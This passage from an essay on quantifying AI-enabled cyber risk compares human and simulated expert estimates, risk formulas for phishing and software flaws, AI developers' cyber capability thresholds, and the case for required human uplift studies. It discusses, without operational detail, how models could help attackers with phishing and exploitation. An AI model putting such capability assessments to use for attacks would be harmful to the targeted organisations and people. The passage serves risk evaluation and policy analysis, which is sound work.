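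The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. One expert gave a value that was only a third of the no-AI baseline, which they had apparently overlooked, and another gave the same estimate for every task, regardless of difficulty. Discussion can correct slips like these, but it doesn't supply the missing facts about how criminals decide what to do.

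Consulting human experts took so much work that the researchers did it for only one of the nine risk models, the one for ransomware. For the others, they used five experts with different backgrounds, all simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they also tried the simulated experts on the ransomware model, the probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but the estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates as with the simulated ones.

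The width of an estimate matters as well as the best guess. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the baseline for some kind of damage runs from $1 million to $12 million, with a most likely value of $2 million and a mean of $3.5 million. If a simulated expert also thinks $2 million is most likely but gives a range from $1.5 million to $2.5 million, the mean falls to $2 million. AI then appears to reduce the damage, although the most likely value hasn't changed. Murray and colleagues believe this kind of effect helps explain why their estimated risk fell in two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies.

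In the other seven, the models of late 2025 increased the estimated risk, most of all for phishing by amateurs. The benchmarks are least suited to estimating that risk, since neither Cybench nor BountyBench contains any social engineering. The phishing estimate relies on a language model's inference from success at technical tasks to success at deceiving people, so the phishing experiments on real people are better evidence.

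The risk models also assume that attackers have full access to a model without effective safeguards, and they don't model defenders' responses in detail. Both choices probably make the estimates too high. The estimates could instead be too low if they understate the risk of rare disasters, which experts find hard to estimate, according to Murray and colleagues. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right. The models are more useful for showing where experts disagree and which measurement would help most.

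The experts may also need new benchmarks already. The researchers estimated the risk from a future model that could solve even the hardest tasks on both existing benchmarks. Mythos Preview has since completed all of Cybench, so the experts can no longer base a higher estimate on that benchmark.

Anterola and colleagues use a similar formula but allow for more than one way in. If an attacker can try both phishing and an unpatched flaw, and the two succeed independently, the chance of getting in is

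1 − (1 − *p*_phish)(1 − *p*_flaw).

If an attacker's chance of getting in through a flaw is 10% (an invented figure), doubling the success rate of phishing from 20% to 40% raises the total chance of getting in from 28% to 46%. If better models raise the chance through a flaw to 50%, the same improvement in phishing raises the total only from 60% to 70%. Social engineering could therefore become less important to some attackers as their models improve technically, even if the models also become more persuasive. Anterola and colleagues say all their parameter values are illustrative, so their model doesn't show whether this is happening.

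### What developers' thresholds measure

AI companies mostly base their decisions on capability thresholds instead of estimates of loss. When a model crosses a threshold, the company has to add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches the "High" level. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development.

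The cyber thresholds of the three main developers differ widely. The table draws on Anterola and colleagues' July 2026 comparison and on OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (framework of September 2025) | Anthropic (policy of February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber threshold | High and Critical | one level | none |
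| Human uplift | "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" at the level matching High | the main criterion, compared with having no generative AI | no criterion |
| Autonomy | central at Critical | not mentioned | no criterion |
| Social engineering | not mentioned | not mentioned | no criterion |

Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm a model would enable, so applying it requires some version of the expected-loss calculation. OpenAI's thresholds depend on what the model can do, so the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold, as Anterola and colleagues note. Anthropic listed cyber operations as a possible threshold without deciding where to set it, and later dropped the category. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic still evaluates cyber capabilities but has not committed to particular safeguards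 in response to any result.

OpenAI's High level covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and both of its examples involve automation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that models might help human attackers enormously before automating anything. OpenAI's wording leaves some room for this, because it introduces automation with "including", but the published evidence has come mainly from models working alone. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI cited a rise in capture-the-flag scores from 27% to 76% in three months when it began planning for models at the High level.

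In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. The announcement cites internal evaluations and expert assessments but mentions no trial with human participants. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*. The lack of a human trial is a minor gap for that level, which is defined by what a model can do "without human intervention" or when given only a high-level goal.

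The gap is larger for social engineering. A model that doubled the number of employees who gave away their passwords, but was mediocre at finding software flaws, could cause heavy losses without coming near the Critical threshold. OpenAI has a separate category for harmful manipulation, but it mainly covers influence operations and elections, and the company calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI prefers to monitor such misuse after release. That makes sense for a model that runs on the company's own servers, although victims may lose money before anyone notices.

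Some thresholds have directly compared a model's help with human performance. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes one from the AI company Magic based on a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks, and one from Meta about flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key tasks, but OpenAI later dropped that test for unknown reasons.

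The RAND trial shows that the productivity test would have been hard to apply. The novices' 2.2-fold gain in speed was above the limit but not statistically significant. A threshold of this kind needs a rule for cases where the estimate is above the limit but the confidence interval extends well below it.

### Whether to require uplift studies

After that trial, Aguirre and colleagues recommended that regulators require developers to report how much uplift their models may provide, and that evaluators make studies of people working with AI a standard part of cyber assessments. Such studies remove some of the guesswork from estimating the chance of success, because they include people's mistakes, the refusals they meet and the point at which they give up. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier paper on using experts in this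 way, also expresses the hope that uplift studies will make risk models less dependent on experts. A legal requirement would stop companies from running studies only on the models they expected to do well.

Murray and colleagues set out the main objections to uplift studies. They are expensive, and some are practically impossible because nobody can recruit a state's best hackers and watch them spy on a real target. Uplift studies also measure only existing models, whereas experts can at least guess about future ones.

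Delay is a related problem. RAND's trial began in September 2025, and the results appeared in late May 2026. At the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February, the length of task that models can complete would have almost quadrupled over that period. Holding back every release that long would also delay models that help defenders repair their systems. But if models were released before the results were ready, the study would describe a model that attackers had already been using for months.

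A requirement would therefore work better if it applied only where the result could change a decision. If a model can already complete realistic attacks alone, the developer should add safeguards without waiting to learn how much the model helps a novice. A trial is more valuable when the model fails alone but might succeed with a person correcting it, because a benchmark would miss that danger. Trials are also valuable for social engineering, where the outcome depends on the person who receives the message. Aguirre and colleagues similarly advise focusing on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

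Regulators would also have to decide how large a study must be. If they required a study without setting its size, a company could test 20 participants per group, find no significant difference, and present the model as safe. The company would have a reason to recruit more people if it had to publish the confidence interval and plan for the largest uplift in that interval.
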